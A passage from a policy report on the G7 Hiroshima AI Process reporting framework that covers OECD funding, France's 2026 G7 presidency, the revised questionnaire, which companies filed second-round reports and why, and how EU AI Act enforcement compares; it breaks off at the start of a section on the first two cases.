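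Project money is easier to raise but less flexible. In 2023, about €38 million of donors' voluntary contributions, roughly an eighth, went towards the OECD's administrative costs. To recover €42 million from this share of contributions alone, the OECD would need more than €300 million in new contributions, which would double the total. Extra projects could pay for more AI specialists, but would contribute much less to the committees and central services those specialists rely on.

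The OECD has created a Priority Fund and a way for several donors to pay for a project together, both intended to make outside money more useful. They are meant for work that involves more than one committee, and AI is an obvious candidate. The OECD gives no amounts for either in the paper and does not say whether AI projects have received any of the money.

It also mentions "new funding sources currently considered by Members" for long-term costs and buildings. This may be a response to doubts about American dues, but the OECD had been working on its long-term finances for years.

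If the OECD relied more on voluntary contributions, donors would have more influence over what it studies. Japan could pay for work on the Hiroshima Process, for example, and the EU could fund research that helped it apply its AI Act. Work on both subjects would then continue, but questions that matter to many members and to no particular donor might receive less attention.

Money from AI companies would create a more direct conflict of interest, because the OECD publishes their reports and can remove them from its register. The OECD has introduced stricter checks on grants from private donors. It tells its members about new voluntary contributions as it accepts them, but its public accounts do not list the donors to its AI work.

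## France's G7 presidency and the relaunch of the reporting framework, 2026

France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026, as the OECD was preparing a new version of the reporting framework. The French government wanted the group to agree again on the dangers of AI and to start measuring AI's environmental impact. It obtained a declaration from all seven members, including the United States, with warmer praise for the Hiroshima Process than Canada had secured. More than 50 organisations promised to file reports under the new version. But most of the identifiable newcomers were French, and by the leaders' summit in June the main AI topic was access to American models.

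### What France wanted

The French Economy Ministry's *Présidence française du G7 filières finances et numérique* (2026), published in February, lists four aims for the digital ministers: safe AI, wider use of AI, a resilient and sustainable digital sector, and the protection of minors online. The ministry wrote that awareness of AI's risks seemed to be fading and that it hoped to build an international consensus on AI safety. It also wanted a common G7 approach to defining open-source AI, and work on the energy, water and metals that digital technology consumes.

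By the ministers' meeting on 29 May, France had added an aim that the United States was very unlikely to share. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French G7 Presidency's press kit for the meeting, said that the EU's binding AI law should have influence beyond Europe, so that nobody gained an advantage from looser rules. In the same city 15 months earlier, Vance had attacked European regulation of American companies.

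Both French documents wrongly date the start of the Hiroshima Process to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, nearly two years after Japan began it. The mistake suggests only a vague knowledge of the process, though it also gave France a reason to treat the reporting framework as partly its own.

Focus 2030's *G7 France 2026 focus on development issues* describes France's general strategy of seeking "shared diagnoses" and putting off binding solutions that might block the talks, mainly to keep the United States involved. Officials from the digital ministries held four rounds of negotiations between February and May, with three shorter meetings in between. The press kit lists Michael Kratsios, who had resisted a standard-setting role for GPAI in 2020, as the American representative in Paris.

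### The ministers' declaration

The G7 ministers adopted a joint declaration on 29 May. It covers all four French themes, but on several points it is much weaker than what France asked for.

| French aim | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| Strong common language on AI safety | AI has "certain risks", including misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and governments should take a "pro-innovation approach" to them |
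| Influence for strict rules beyond Europe | Nothing |
| A common definition of open-source AI | A "vision" meant to clarify the terms for different degrees of openness |
| Technical co-operation on detecting AI-generated content | Further talks between national experts, which may help to improve a French detection tool |
| Shared methods of measuring environmental impact | Voluntary sharing of knowledge about energy and resource use |
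| Principles to protect minors online | A common set of principles |

Energy was the main dispute with the United States. According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said the Americans did not accept at the start of the talks that the subject needed discussion. In Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, she called their change of mind "a huge step" but admitted that France would have liked to go further.

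In the final text, the ministers recognised that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids and that digital technology uses more and more natural resources. They did not mention carbon emissions, climate change or water. France had planned this part of the talks under the heading of sustainability, but the published heading is "resource efficiency". The passage on energy still has two stray square brackets, next to the words "resilience" and "affordable", probably from late bargaining.

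The United States agreed to both the declaration and the leaders' later passages on AI. France also issued papers in the name of its own presidency on resource efficiency, measuring the energy needs of AI models, and AI agents. These come closest to being texts without American support. The ministers "note" this work, a diplomatic term for acknowledging a paper without endorsing it.

The passage on the Hiroshima Process is more favourable. The ministers had recognised the role of the reporting framework at Montréal. In Paris they commended its revised version and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk more consistent. They also planned talks with the OECD and an international network of government AI testing institutes on how to compare different risk assessments. Such comparisons could eventually make the company reports more useful, although the ministers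 set no date for a result.

Some of this was Japan's work. According to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), Japan's state minister Horiuchi Noriko called at the meeting for a larger Friends Group and more reports from small companies. The ministers welcomed the group's Action Plan and its expansion to more developing countries, but they did not ask any company to file a report.

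The ministers also credited G7 work with "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. By CAIDP's count, the number of reports had not risen as of early May, so the ministers presumably meant the pledges that the OECD had announced the day before.

### Evian

The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, and American policy largely determined what they discussed about AI. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported for Reuters that Trump had told Anthropic the week before to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds. Other governments wanted to use one of these models, Mythos, which finds flaws in software, to defend their own systems. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes the order as a suspension of two models, which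 Anthropic then shut down worldwide without warning.

Newsday reported that Macron called the restriction "strictly nationalist" but thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of such models. He spent much of the summit looking for a way around it. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the best American models. According to Stargardter, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, and he expected progress within weeks.

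On the last day the leaders had a working lunch with AI executives, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was only the second time that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the governments not to leave the rules to AI companies. The Code of Conduct was written for these executives' companies, so the lunch would have been an obvious occasion to ask for new reports, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone did.

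The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central banks to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on jobs and productivity. It also asks the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process, the Code or the reporting framework, although the leaders had promised to raise awareness of it a year earlier at Kananaskis.

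Bitter argues that the substance of Evian's digital commitments outweighed their smaller share of the total, and quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations" of AI models as evidence. That phrase comes from a separate G7 text on children, in which the leaders wanted evaluations of how AI affects minors' safety. They did not agree in that text to test frontier models independently for other dangers.

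The text on children shows how far the United States would go when it cared about a subject. The leaders wrote that companies need to build parental controls and age checks into chatbots "in a timely manner", according to Asianet Newsable's *G7, India Demand Overhaul of Digital World for Children's Safety*, and told their ministers to assess progress on the whole subject by the end of the year. On the reporting framework, they made no demand of companies and set no deadline. American dislike of regulation therefore cannot fully explain why the G7 asked so little of developers on other risks. France may not have pressed the point, or the other members may have had other priorities.

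### How version 2.0 works

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May, after testing it with organisations in seven countries. Tech7, a group of technology industry associations from the G7 countries, organised the launch event. In its press release, the OECD described the revision as a way to extend the framework "beyond large model developers" to other companies that build or use AI, especially small ones.

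The largest change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the use of tick boxes, which should make reports easier to compare than the original's open-ended answers did. A company ticks the methods it uses to find risks, such as testing by its own staff, testing by outsiders or public benchmarks, then describes in its own words who decides whether to release a system and what evidence they need. A reader can now count how many companies use outside testers without working through every report. But a company can tick that box without naming the testers or publishing their findings, and the OECD still does not check the answers.

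The OECD also merged overlapping questions. In the original form, companies described in several places how they received and shared reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and most of this is now under one question. The form has 31 main questions, down from 39, but it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups, some of which apply only after a "yes", so it is not clearly shorter. It is probably easier to complete, because ticking a box takes less time than writing a paragraph and companies can save a draft.

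Some companies had thought the original was only for large developers, so version 2.0 asks each company to select one or more roles: model developer, application developer (which builds products on top of a model) or deployer (which puts those products to use). These are not separate questionnaires. Everyone sees the same form, with labels that recommend each question for certain roles:

- 30 of the 31 questions for model developers
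- 30 for application developers
- 22 for deployers

The labels therefore let deployers skip nine questions, while developers can skip hardly any. Only the question about the sources of training data applies solely to model developers. Companies can also tick a box stating that their contracts leave security to the model or infrastructure provider, which is an honest answer for a small firm with no control over the model it uses.

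The form now includes questions about AI agents, which the original did not mention. Agents are systems that plan and act with some independence, for instance by using other software. Companies report whether they limit what an agent may do, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor agents and keep logs. They can also answer "Not currently implemented". Elsewhere in the form, companies can report whether they can interrupt an agent mid-task and whether they assess the risks of several agents interacting.

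Version 2.0 also covers severe risks in more detail than the original. Companies must explain at what point they would consider such a risk unreasonable or, if they have no formal threshold, how they decide. To avoid duplicating work, they can refer to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or to American risk guidance.

Some social concerns became less prominent. The OECD had asked about "harmful bias", disinformation and support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, whereas the new wording is mostly about "fairness", "information integrity" and "public benefits". The change is broadly in line with American complaints about cultural agendas, but no published draft shows who asked for it. The list of copyright safeguards now also includes the option that a company's training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which resembles a legal argument for using copyrighted work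 more than a safeguard for its owners.

### What a broader audience costs

The case for reaching more companies is reasonable. A hospital or a bank can cause harm with a model that its developer tested carefully, and small firms have had fewer ways to show the public what they do. In the first round, these firms tended to share risk information in contracts with clients, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

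However, a report by a company that buys its model from someone else contains little about that model. If the company ticks the box that leaves security to its provider, the reader has to look for the provider's report. If the provider has not filed a current one, the information is missing, no matter how many of its customers have filed.

The new form still includes demanding questions for large developers, so it did not cause this problem. But governments could misjudge the framework's success if they count only the total number of reports. Fifty reports from application companies would look like rapid growth after a first round of 25, even if fewer frontier developers took part. The OECD invited organisations to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Readers would notice a drop in frontier developers only if the OECD reported on the largest developers separately.

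### The 55 pledges

The OECD (2026) published the names of 55 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, but not their countries or sizes. Fifteen had filed before and 40 were new, based on a comparison with the first-round register. The table groups the repeat filers and the better-known newcomers by headquarters country.

| Country | Filed in the first round | New |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | None of the well-known companies |
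| Japan | ABEJA, Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | None of the well-known companies |
| France | None | At least 20, including Mistral AI, H Company, Capgemini, Criteo, Sopra Steria and RATP |
| Canada | TELUS | Cohere, OpenText |
| Germany | KYP.ai | Zalando |
| India and Korea | Infosys, Fayston Preparatory School | None of the well-known companies |

At least half of the 40 newcomers are French, and the share is probably much higher, because many of the others are little-known firms that are also likely to be French. The French newcomers include specialists in legal research, customer-service calls and video analysis, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and CEA, a public research body. The sudden change from the first round and the announcement in Paris under a French presidency strongly suggest that French officials or industry groups recruited them,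 much as Japan seems to have recruited its own companies before the first round.

Mistral, which develops large models and had helped design the original questionnaire, is the most valuable newcomer. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is another gain. Along with H Company, which builds AI agents, they fit the Code's original audience much better than most of the other newcomers.

Fewer American companies were on the list this time. Anthropic and Google, which had filed reports in the first round, were missing, as were Meta and the other large companies that had not taken part in that round. Companies can file at any time without pledging, so a missing name does not mean a company refused to report. But Anthropic and Google had both pledged before the first round and did not do so this time. Their reports were also more than a year old by then, which is grounds for removal from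 the register.

Neither company has publicly linked its absence to American policy. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American and made the pledge, which is evidence against a general American withdrawal. Ten first-round filers were missing altogether, including NTT and Hitachi in Japan, so some companies may not have decided by late May.

### New political weight or French recruits

France did more for the framework than Canada had. It provided a public event for the relaunch, secured better wording from the ministers and brought in companies from a G7 country that had been absent. It had the most success with companies at home, where a government has the most influence. It did not recruit any of the large American developers that had stayed out of the first round, and the list has no well-known company from Britain or Italy.

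Political support for the reporting framework came mostly from ministers. When Macron brought the leaders and chief executives together, his priority was European access to American models. Kirton had expected the recent shocks to bring American and other G7 interests closer, partly because companies would prefer one common approach to eight sets of rules. The leaders agreed to further talks about the risks but did not use their existing common approach to reporting.

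The week also showed that the United States still had far more power than France to make a frontier developer act. A single American order took two of the most advanced models off the market, while the Code had relied on persuasion for more than two years. However, the United States used its power to control access rather than to make companies publish more.

The ministers closed their declaration by welcoming the American presidency of 2027, but they left it no specific task on the Hiroshima Process.

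## The second round of company reports, June to November 2026

The reports filed from June 2026 are the best available test of whether American companies would keep using the Hiroshima Process without their own government's encouragement. The large American companies had already promised their 2025 reports when the framework opened. By mid-2026 they had had more than a year to drop out, but hardly any did. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed again, Google almost certainly did too, and Amazon had promised a report but not yet delivered it. No other large American company joined them.

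### Who filed

By 30 November the OECD's register had 35 reports under version 2.0, compared with 25 in the first round. The OECD published 31 of them on 2 October and the other four during November.

| Country | First round, 2025 | Second round, to 30 November 2026 | Filed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 1 |
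| Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 16 |

France's ten reports account for the whole increase from the first round to the second. The French filers include the transport operator RATP, the legal research company Jus Mundi and the freelance marketplace Malt. Criteo, an advertising company founded in France, appears in the register under Luxembourg.

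The United Kingdom and Italy are the only G7 countries without a report in either round. Britain's absence is more surprising, because its government had said so much about AI safety since hosting the first global summit on the subject in 2023.

Five reports came from outside the G7 in each round, including Criteo's in 2026. The growth of Japan's Friends Group had not yet led more companies outside the G7 to report. The video company Milestone, the only filer in Denmark, and the model developer AI21, the only one in Israel, did not report again.

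Nine of the 25 first-round organisations had not filed again by the end of November. Besides Milestone, AI21 and Amazon, they were ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank in Japan, KYP.ai in Germany, TELUS Digital in Canada and West Lake in the United States. All nine had last reported more than a year earlier, which is grounds for removal, but their old reports were still in the register. The OECD evidently prefers to wait for late companies rather than remove them.

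Nineteen organisations were new, and the Canadian developer Cohere is probably the most important. Most of the others are less well known, and several are small firms of the kind version 2.0 was meant to attract.

### The American companies

The table shows the American filers in both rounds and four prominent companies that filed in neither. The page counts come from the appendix to the study by Bogen and colleagues.

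| Company | First-round report | Pages | Pledged in May 2026 | Second-round report by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | 28 | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | 15 April 2025 | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | 23 | Yes | No |
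| West Lake | 17 March 2025 | 13 | No | No |
| Felaris Global | None | | No | Yes |
| SUHUL LLC | None | | No | Yes |
| Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Apple | None | | No | No |

Google's second report is inferred from a copy of the register from 30 November, in which one American entry in each round has no name. The unnamed first-round entry is dated 18 April 2025, the same date as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and no other American organisation filed that day. The unnamed American entry from 2026 is therefore very likely Google's too, since the same fault would have removed the name both times.

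The list of pledges has a similar gap. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations in May, not including Google, but a name is missing between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would fall alphabetically. If Google did pledge, Anthropic was the only one of the six large American companies that filed reports in 2025 that did not pledge.

Anthropic filed a report despite its dispute with the US government over foreign access to its models, possibly before the other companies did. The OECD labelled Anthropic's report as second quarter of 2026 and those of Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce as third quarter. Since the framework reopened at the end of May, Anthropic probably filed in June, the month in which the government told it to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models. The labels are not fully reliable, however, because NTT's report of April 2025 is labelled as first quarter.

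Amazon was the only large American company that had pledged to report but still had not. This may mean little, because Amazon also reported late in the first round.

Large American companies did not drop out more often than large Japanese ones, although the US government had stopped promoting the framework and Japan's promoted it constantly. Five of the six American companies filed again, compared with six of the eight Japanese ones. These numbers are too small to show that American companies were more likely to stay, but they give no sign that the loss of US government support drove companies away.

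The two new American filers, Felaris Global and SUHUL, are little known, and they offset the loss of West Lake and the absence of Amazon only in number. No large American company has joined the framework since it opened in February 2025, and neither the Canadian and French presidencies nor the shorter form changed that.

Some companies that did not file reports still published information about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and EU compliance deadlines approached. Meta and xAI therefore had material they could have used in a report to the OECD, but chose not to file one.

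### Pledges and reports

About six months after the OECD announced pledges from 55 organisations, 20 of them had filed reports. This count treats "One Malt" on the list of pledges as Malt Community in the register. Including Google, the count would be 21 out of 56.

Organisations that had reported before were much more likely to keep their word.

| Group | Pledged | Filed by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
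| First-round filers | 15 | 10 |
| Newcomers | 40 | 10 |

All 13 companies that pledged before the first round eventually filed. The May 2026 list was longer but a much less reliable guide to who would file. Companies could easily add their names during a G7 event in Paris, and many of the newcomers were small firms that had never completed the form.

French companies account for many of the missing reports. At least 20 of the newcomers on the list were French, and eight of these had filed, counting Criteo. Mistral AI and H Company, the two whose work best fits the Code, had not. Neither had Capgemini, Sopra Steria or the public research body CEA, which are all large enough to have staff who could complete a report. France still gained more reports than any other country, but its success looked considerably bigger in May than it did in November.

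All three Canadian organisations on the list (Cohere, OpenText and TELUS) filed reports, as did League, a health technology company that had not pledged. Four of the seven Japanese companies on the list also filed, as did NTT and Hitachi, which were not on it.

In all, 14 organisations filed reports without being on the pledge list, or 15 if Google had not pledged. The list therefore poorly predicted both who would report and who would not. Governments that want to show progress would do better to count reports than pledges.

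The OECD also gave companies more time to report. In July its website listed 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis. By 23 November, when the OECD published *Inside AI risk management*, the deadline had moved to 15 January 2027, most likely because too few pledging companies had reported. The full analysis will therefore appear in 2027, under the American G7 presidency.

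The delay could make the analysis more useful if it allows Amazon and Mistral to be included. However, a deadline that moves by four and a half months puts little pressure on a company that is already late, and the OECD has no other way to apply pressure.

### What the companies reported about AI agents

The OECD published its first detailed findings on 1 December in *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi. The paper uses the 31 reports from October to study how organisations manage AI agents. The original form had no questions on agents, so there are no comparable figures for 2025.

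Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have only a handful for internal research, while at least one company has put agent features into thousands of product releases. Their uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

Russo and Choi then looked at what these 26 do about the risks:

- 20 reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents
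- 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's whole life, from design to operation
- 8 described assessments of the whole system around the model

The last practice, assessing the whole system, is perhaps the most important for agents. A model that only writes text can do limited damage, but the same model can delete files or spend money if someone connects it to the right tools. The assessment covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it is supposed to do. Companies described methods such as threat modelling, in which staff work out how an attacker or a fault could cause harm, and reviews of how the software fits together.

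This work does not require a large safety team. One organisation with fewer than ten employees examines each AI tool for what it "could do without human action". A small company that buys its model cannot test it thoroughly, but it can decide what to connect the model to. This is the best argument so far for opening the framework to companies that only use AI.

The fall from 20 organisations to 8 may partly reflect the form. The OECD gave companies a box to tick if they had specific practices for identifying risks from agents, with a space for details. It provided no such box for assessing the whole system, so companies had to think of mentioning it themselves. Some of the other 18 may do this work without having written about it. Some of the 20 may also do less than their answer suggests, since ticking a box takes little effort.

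Six of the 26 reporting organisations that build or deploy agents gave no specific way of identifying the risks. All 26 volunteered to describe their safety practices in public, and companies that did not volunteer could well be less careful.

As in the first round, nobody has checked the answers. The totals also give every organisation the same weight, so Fayston, the Korean school, counts for as much as OpenAI. Of the organisations with agents, 77% reported having specific practices, but those practices do not necessarily cover 77% of the agents in use.

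### Anthropic's first report and the new questions

Anthropic is a good company for testing whether a second report adds anything new, because its first report had so much room for improvement.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to another page, nearly always on the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic named a section of the hub when asked how it classifies risks, how it tests models before release, how it protects model weights and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

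The other six answers contain some information. Anthropic confirmed that it uses incident reports to identify risks and that its staff learn about its safety policy when they join. It also mentioned an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

This was a weakness of the report, not necessarily of Anthropic's disclosure as a whole. The hub and its linked documents may have contained more than other companies' full answers. But Anthropic wrote that it updates the hub with each new model, so the pages it cited in April 2025 may have changed since.

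OpenAI filled out the same form differently, describing its basic method in the report itself. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins by explaining that the company tracks several categories of risk, scores its models in each, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches a "High" level of capability.

Version 2.0 makes Anthropic's approach harder, though still possible. Three of the changes would matter most for a developer like Anthropic:

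| Subject | Anthropic's answer in 2025 | What version 2.0 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | A reference to the hub | Whether independent testers tried to make the model misbehave, and whether any government AI safety institute took part |
| Secure testing | A reference to the hub | Which of 15 measures the company uses, such as cutting a test system off from the internet |
| Decisions to release a model | No separate question | Who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need and what safeguards must be in place |

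A company can still avoid being specific. The form lets it describe its secure testing in general terms instead of ticking the 15 boxes, and it can paste a link into a space meant for text. In some places the OECD now asks for links, such as one to the page where outsiders can report a vulnerability.

A second report from Anthropic or any other developer would be a clear improvement if it named the people who can stop a release and stated what evidence would make them do so. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and properly independent audits. Version 2.0 includes direct questions about the first two, so full answers could fill gaps in public knowledge. Neither the OECD's totals for all 31 organisations nor the fact that a company filed twice can show whether a particular American developer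 gave such answers.

### Why the American companies stayed

The simplest explanation is that filing again took little work. Even if legal review of every answer meant that a company needed ten times the three to four hours the OECD estimated, the expense would be trivial for Microsoft or Google.

A developer that had taken part in other schemes could also answer much of the form from existing documents. Besides European and American guidance, the OECD lets companies refer to international technical standards and to the thresholds that developers adopted after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. One box on the form is based on a commitment that companies made in New Delhi to test models in more languages.

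The record on pledges fits this explanation. Two-thirds of the first-round filers on the list had reported by the end of November, compared with a quarter of the newcomers, who had to start from nothing. But the first-round filers were also larger on average and had already shown that they cared about the process, so the newcomers' extra work is not the only possible reason for the difference.

Filling in the form takes little effort, which explains why a company would not bother to leave. It is a weaker explanation of why a company wanted to take part, since Meta could fill in the form as easily as OpenAI.

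### Business customers

Salesforce has given the fullest public account of its reasons, in two posts its managers wrote about the framework for the OECD's blog. The earlier post, *Building a responsible AI future*, says that business customers "require" trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. In July 2026, Paula Goldman, who heads ethical use at the company, argued in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the main obstacle to responsible AI was regulatory fragmentation. She argued that countries define risk and transparency differently, which makes compliance harder for a company that sells worldwide, and that a common report would help.

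These posts are partly advertising for Salesforce and the framework, but they are consistent with what companies told researchers privately in 2025, that business customers were among the main readers they had in mind.

The American filers fit fairly well too. All five companies that stayed sell AI to other businesses on a large scale. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and Apple from devices, so neither depends as much on convincing business customers such as banks that its AI is safe. Nvidia is an exception because nearly all its customers are businesses, although they mostly buy chips. So is xAI, which sells businesses access to its models but has never filed.

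It is also unclear how many customers read the reports. Very few may do so if purchasing departments still rely on private questionnaires and contracts, as they did before 2025.

### European law

EU law gives companies another reason to have the answers ready. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, 80% of the questions are on subjects that the EU rules also cover. Of these, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

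The second figure is a share of the first, so a little under half of all the questions show strong or partial alignment. Another third only share a subject with the European filing, and a company would have to write new answers for them. The overlap is large enough to save work, but a company could not simply copy its European filing into its OECD report.

Taking part has no legal value in Europe either. The OECD states in the register that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a company that wanted only to satisfy the European Commission could skip the Hiroshima Process.

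Meta and xAI again did not file reports, although both offer AI in Europe and published fuller safety frameworks as the deadlines approached. European law probably made reporting easier for companies that already wanted to do it, but it did not persuade the others.

### Japanese and French persuasion

Japan had long encouraged these companies to take part. All six large American filers from the first round belong to its Partners' Community, which gave them regular contact with Japanese officials and may have made it slightly embarrassing to stop filing.

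But all six had pledged to report before they joined, so membership cannot have caused their first reports. Membership had a weak effect on companies that had not yet filed. Adobe and Palo Alto Networks became partners in 2025 and had filed nothing by the end of November 2026. Japan could apparently help keep companies reporting once they had started, but it had trouble getting other American partners to file.

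There is even less evidence that France influenced American companies. At least four of them pledged at France's public relaunch of the framework, and three of those four filed reports. But all four had already reported before France took over the presidency.

The OECD let companies help rewrite the questionnaire, which may have mattered more than either government's approach. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, and Microsoft worked on it in an informal OECD task force, according to IT Brief Australia. A company that has helped write a form has a stronger reason to complete it and is less likely to object to the questions. But Meta helped with the original questionnaire and never filed a report.

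### No American objection

The companies could also file without annoying their government. The Trump administration disliked vague codes of conduct, but it never told companies to stop reporting. In May 2026 it joined the other G7 members in commending the revised framework, so an American company worried about the political risk could cite that commendation.

The second round therefore shows that American companies would report without pressure from the US government, but they might not if it objected. A company that depends on federal contracts or export licences would probably stop filing a voluntary report if an official asked it to.

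### What the register cannot separate

Low reporting costs, business customers, European law, foreign persuasion and American tolerance all applied to the five companies at the same time. The register cannot show which of these mattered most, because there are so few companies and no condition changed on its own between the rounds. Several are also connected. For example, European law lowers the cost of reporting, and customers may have learned from the law to ask for the information.

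The companies that never filed help a little in explaining why others did. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Apple could all afford to report, and the US government had not told them not to. Having the money and facing no government objection probably allowed the other companies to continue, but something else must have made them start. The clearest difference is that the companies that continued had all committed themselves by February 2025. No large American company without such an early pledge has filed in either round.

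The companies may have reported again out of habit. Once a company has a report, an employee responsible for it and a place on a public list, it can continue almost by default but has to decide to stop. Or the companies may have had good commercial reasons to report in 2025 that still applied in 2026. Interviews like those Ema and colleagues conducted after the first round could help distinguish these explanations, especially if they included someone from Meta.

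## European enforcement, British testing and US talks with China, to December 2026

Companies in the OECD's register can stop reporting at any time, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from some of them and fine them. By December it was preparing to use these powers against the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government had persuaded American companies to let it test their models, and the United States had begun to discuss AI incidents with China. These developments took place outside the G7 and the OECD but affected what both could achieve.

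### What European law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that offers such a model in the EU has had to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
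- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers of these models must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

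These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with more detail, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is voluntary, like the G7's Code of Conduct, but a developer that declines to sign this one must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

For the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

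### Who signed

The Commission listed 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. Among the best-known developers, those that signed were largely the ones that reported to the OECD.

| Company | EU code of practice, August 2025 | Reports to the OECD by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Both rounds |
| Google | Signed | First round and almost certainly the second |
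| Amazon | Signed | First round only |
| Cohere | Signed | Second round only |
| Mistral AI | Signed | None, despite a pledge |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | None |
| Meta | Refused | None |

Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had also not taken part in the OECD's framework, so it may object to this kind of commitment in general, not only to European rules.

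Five American companies both signed the EU's whole code and reported to the OECD. They had pledged their first OECD reports by February 2025, months before the code was finished, so the code cannot be why they joined the Hiroshima Process.

xAI is the most interesting case. It has never filed a report with the OECD, but it accepted the part of the EU code that deals with the most serious dangers. The simplest explanation is that the law already bound it to manage those risks if it wanted to sell in Europe, and the chapter offered a convenient way of showing that it did. Neither Japan nor France had comparable leverage when they promoted the reporting framework.

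### Reporting an incident

The EU's system differs most clearly from the G7's in its rules on incidents. Both the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Code, however, are meant to get information about accidents and misuse to people outside the company involved.

| | EU duty | OECD questionnaire, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Developers of models with systemic risk | Nobody; any eligible organisation may |
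| What they provide | The facts of each serious incident and possible remedies | A description of how they receive and share reports of incidents |
| When | "Without undue delay" | In their next report, if they file one |
| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Everyone |
| If a company does not comply | A possible investigation and fine | Possible removal from the register |

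The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem.

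A company could answer the OECD's question very well by describing its reporting channels, the staff who run them and the organisations it warns, without revealing whether any incident had occurred. Under the European rules, the AI Office should learn about a particular incident while there is still time to act.

The one real advantage of the OECD's system is that the public can read the answers. Reports to the AI Office are largely confidential, and a customer in Tokyo or a researcher in Toronto has no right to see them. Ségerie and Salter note this difference in a guest article on the OECD's blog and argue that the two systems can complement each other. The article gives their own views, not the OECD's.

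### The first two cases

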